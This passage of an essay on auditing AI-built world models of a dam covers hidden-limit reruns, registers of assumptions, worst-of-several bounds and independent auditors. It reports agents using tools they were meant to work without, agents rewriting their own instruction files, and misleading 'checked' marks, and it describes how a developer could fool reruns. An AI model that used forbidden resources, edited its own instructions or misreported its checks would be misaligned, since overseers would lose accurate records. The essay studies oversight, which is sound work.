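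Hiding the limit takes more than leaving it out of the instructions. An AI that knows dam engineering might guess it, much as Claude Sonnet 5.5 named Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs although the files didn't mention it. The AI may also find the limit in a file. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt to measure how much a set of software tools helped AI agents play unfamiliar games. Six agents in the control group were supposed to work without the tools, but all six found them on the same disk and used them, and Wu withdrew the conclusion that the tools made no difference. So the limit shouldn't appear in any file that the AI can open, including old drafts.

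If the two groups of runs agree, the auditor has learned only that the limit doesn't influence the AI. The AI may still be too optimistic in both groups.

### When a person revises the instructions

A developer can also select an assumption before the rerun by changing the instructions. Suppose the first draft of the dam model fails, so the developer adds "the gates have separate motors" to the instructions and tries again. The statement is true, but it leads the AI to assume that the gates never fail together. An auditor who reruns the final instructions will get that assumption every time, whether the limit is hidden or shown, and will find no sign of selection.

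Gunsilius and colleagues rule this out by assuming that nobody changes the instructions after seeing results. Real projects will seldom satisfy that assumption unless someone enforces it. The auditor would need a dated copy of every version of the instructions and a record of the verifier's verdict on each draft, and could then begin the reruns from the earliest version. These records would also show how many drafts the developer had submitted.

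The record auditors use has to come from software that neither the AI nor the developer can edit. In one batch of Wu's experiments, the agents rewrote their own instruction file in all 26 workspaces, mostly to shorten it. No rule forbade this, so it wasn't cheating, but an auditor who later read the file wouldn't have seen the original instructions.

### A register of assumptions

An auditor also needs to know the model's assumptions, which the AI can be made to list as it works. Wu's system, Kepler, does this on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. The AI writes its theory of each game as a program and keeps a notebook in which it should mark each claim as "checked" or "assumed". Software replays the program against the recorded history of the game. Before each move, the program predicts the next screen if it can, and a wrong prediction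 cancels the rest of the plan.

A similar register for the dam might look like this. The last column gives the risk if only that row changes, starting from the AI's original estimate of 0.000001.

| Assumption | Value | Status | Evidence the AI didn't use | Yearly risk if changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a large flood | 0.01 | Checked against 100 years of gauge records | Chronicles of seven more floods | 0.000005 |
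| Chance that a gate fails to open | 0.01 | Checked against the manufacturer's tests | Maintenance logs from similar dams | 0.000009 |
| Share of gate failures with a common cause | 0 | Assumed | The shared power supply | 0.000011 |
| Wave from a landslide | None | No entry | Not known | 0.0002 |

The "checked" marks are true, but two of the three choices that made the dam look safe are marked this way. A reviewer who examined only the rows marked "assumed" would correct the common-cause share and still pass the dam. The fourth column is therefore more useful than the third, because selective choices show up in the evidence the modeller set aside. The register should also give the risk with every row changed together, because the first three changes produce a failure only in combination.

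The landslide has a row in this example only because we assumed that somebody thought of it. An AI writing the register itself would leave it out.

Kepler's checks also have gaps. A move goes ahead even if the program makes no prediction, and nothing makes the AI mark its claims correctly. In one game, the AI wrote in its notebook that its program reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 recorded screen changes. It then searched about 410 million possible configurations without finding a solution, because the program lacked a rule for how a moving object was deflected. The saved animation showed the deflection, but the AI had been working from text versions of the screens after they had settled.

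### Several models and the worst bound

A developer could have several AIs write separate models of the dam and certify the dam only if the highest of their risk bounds meets the limit. Extra models then cannot lower the reported risk, as they can when the developer picks the most favorable one.

It works less well if the AIs overlook the same things. Suppose each of five AIs has a 70% chance of leaving out the landslide. If their omissions were independent, all five would miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵). But suppose that half the time the project description contains no hint of unstable slopes, so every AI misses the landslide. The other half of the time, each AI independently has a 40% chance of missing it. Each AI's overall chance of missing it is still 70%, but the chance that all five do is now 51%.

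Most of the AIs that Djaffal and colleagues tested left out expected features in open-ended situations, which is some evidence that different AIs make similar omissions. They point out that a planner can't make up for such an omission because it calculates safety inside the model. Using AIs from different companies should help somewhat. Giving them different source material, such as a geological survey for one and maintenance records for another, would probably help more.

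Taking the worst bound also penalises honest developers. Suppose honest drafts scatter around a risk of 0.00003, and a typical draft is about three times too high or too low. The worst of five will usually be nearly four times the middle value, or about 0.00011, so the dam fails the check even though its central estimate is less than a third of the limit. That margin may be sensible for a dam above a town, but one careless draft could also block a safe project.

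The developer will naturally want to challenge the draft with the worst estimate. Reviewers should check the draft with the lowest estimate just as closely, or they will repeat the mistake of the bank analyst who rechecked only the unwelcome estimates. Someone other than the developer should also decide in advance how many drafts there will be and which AIs will write them. Otherwise, the developer could run many sets of five and submit the mildest set.

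### Values from outside and records held back

People outside the project could fix some of the values, as bank regulators do for losses on company loans. A dam authority might set the flood rate at 0.05 and the share of common-cause gate failures at 10%. The AI could still decide whether the dam passed by choosing between a gate failure rate of 1% and 3%. It could do the same with whichever of the three values the authority left open. The authority would need to fix all three, or at least require the least favourable value it could defend for any it did not fix.

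Experiments by Miao and colleagues suggest that fixing one choice isn't enough. When they told every agent which quantity to estimate, so that none could switch to a more convenient one, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs remained similar. Fixed values can also stay wrong for decades, as the clean-up figures at Indian Point did. They work better for quantities that many projects share, such as gate failure rates, than for quantities specific to one site, such as the slope above a particular reservoir.

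Testing predictions against records is the least subjective check, provided the AI hasn't already seen the records. The auditor could withhold the town chronicles and ask the AI to forecast from the gauge alone. If the yearly chance of a large flood were 0.01, the chance of seven or more in 60 years would be about 2 in a million, so the chronicles would decisively contradict the model. The developer could answer that the chroniclers counted smaller floods as large ones, and that claim would need checking. But the developer could no longer quietly leave the chronicles out.

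A model that predicts well can still be unsafe. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe, because errors can also enter through the observations, the planning or later updates. Kepler's program predicted more than 99% of the recorded changes correctly but lacked the rule it needed. Similarly, a dam model can forecast the water level on every ordinary day without including a landslide that no record contains. Only people who know the site, or a separate model built from the site's geology, are likely to add the landslide.

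### Who would do the auditing?

The developer shouldn't run these tests on its own AI, for the same reasons that a bank's validators need independence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors check AI companies' safety claims using confidential information. Their proposal covers whole companies, including security and management, but doesn't specifically discuss world models. Several of the researchers work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing.

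One proposal for auditing AI companies describes four levels of assurance. The lowest is about the best that auditors of these companies achieve today, and the proposal recommends it for all leading developers. At the second level, auditors get more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The proposal recommends that the most advanced companies reach this level soon. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

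In the rerun tests, the auditor has to trust that the developer has handed over the same AI that wrote the model, along with all its instructions and logs. A developer that secretly substituted a more cautious AI, or deleted 19 failed drafts, would pass the tests. Reruns can therefore expose selective choice by a developer that cooperates, but they can't detect falsification on their own.

Some of their other recommendations would help with the dam:

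- Auditors should choose their own tests, which would let them decide how many drafts to run and when to hide the limit.
- Standard contracts should stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and auditors should disclose their financial ties to the companies.
- Findings should state the assumptions they rest on and lapse when one of those stops being true. The dam's certificate would lapse if the gauge recorded another large flood or the operator rewired the gates.
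- A non-profit body, working to standards that the government approves, should oversee the auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation.

Auditors would also need a preserved copy of the AI. Companies update and retire their AI models, and Miao and colleagues warn that this limits exact replication. If a question arises ten years after certification, the auditor may no longer be able to rerun the AI.

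AI auditors are unlikely to know much about landslides, so auditing a world model of a dam would require a joint team that included flood and gate engineers. Brundage and colleagues suggest using subcontractors and consortia when one firm lacks the expertise.

Public funders could pay for the first trials. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the kind of design that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Such a funder has no dam to certify, so it could run the hidden-limit test on a system whose true risk engineers already know well, and find out whether the test catches a modeller told to be lenient.
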